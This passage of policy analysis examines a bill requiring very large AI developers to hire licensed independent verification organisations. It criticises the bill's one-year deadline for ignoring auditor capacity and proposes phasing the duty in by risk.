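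The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. But the bill's deadline for developers takes little account of capacity. All existing very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If that IVO could take only one client, the other developers would face the same deadline, and the Under Secretary would face pressure to license weaker applicants. Congress could avoid this by phasing in the duty as the number of qualified IVOs grows, starting with the developers whose models pose the greatest risk.
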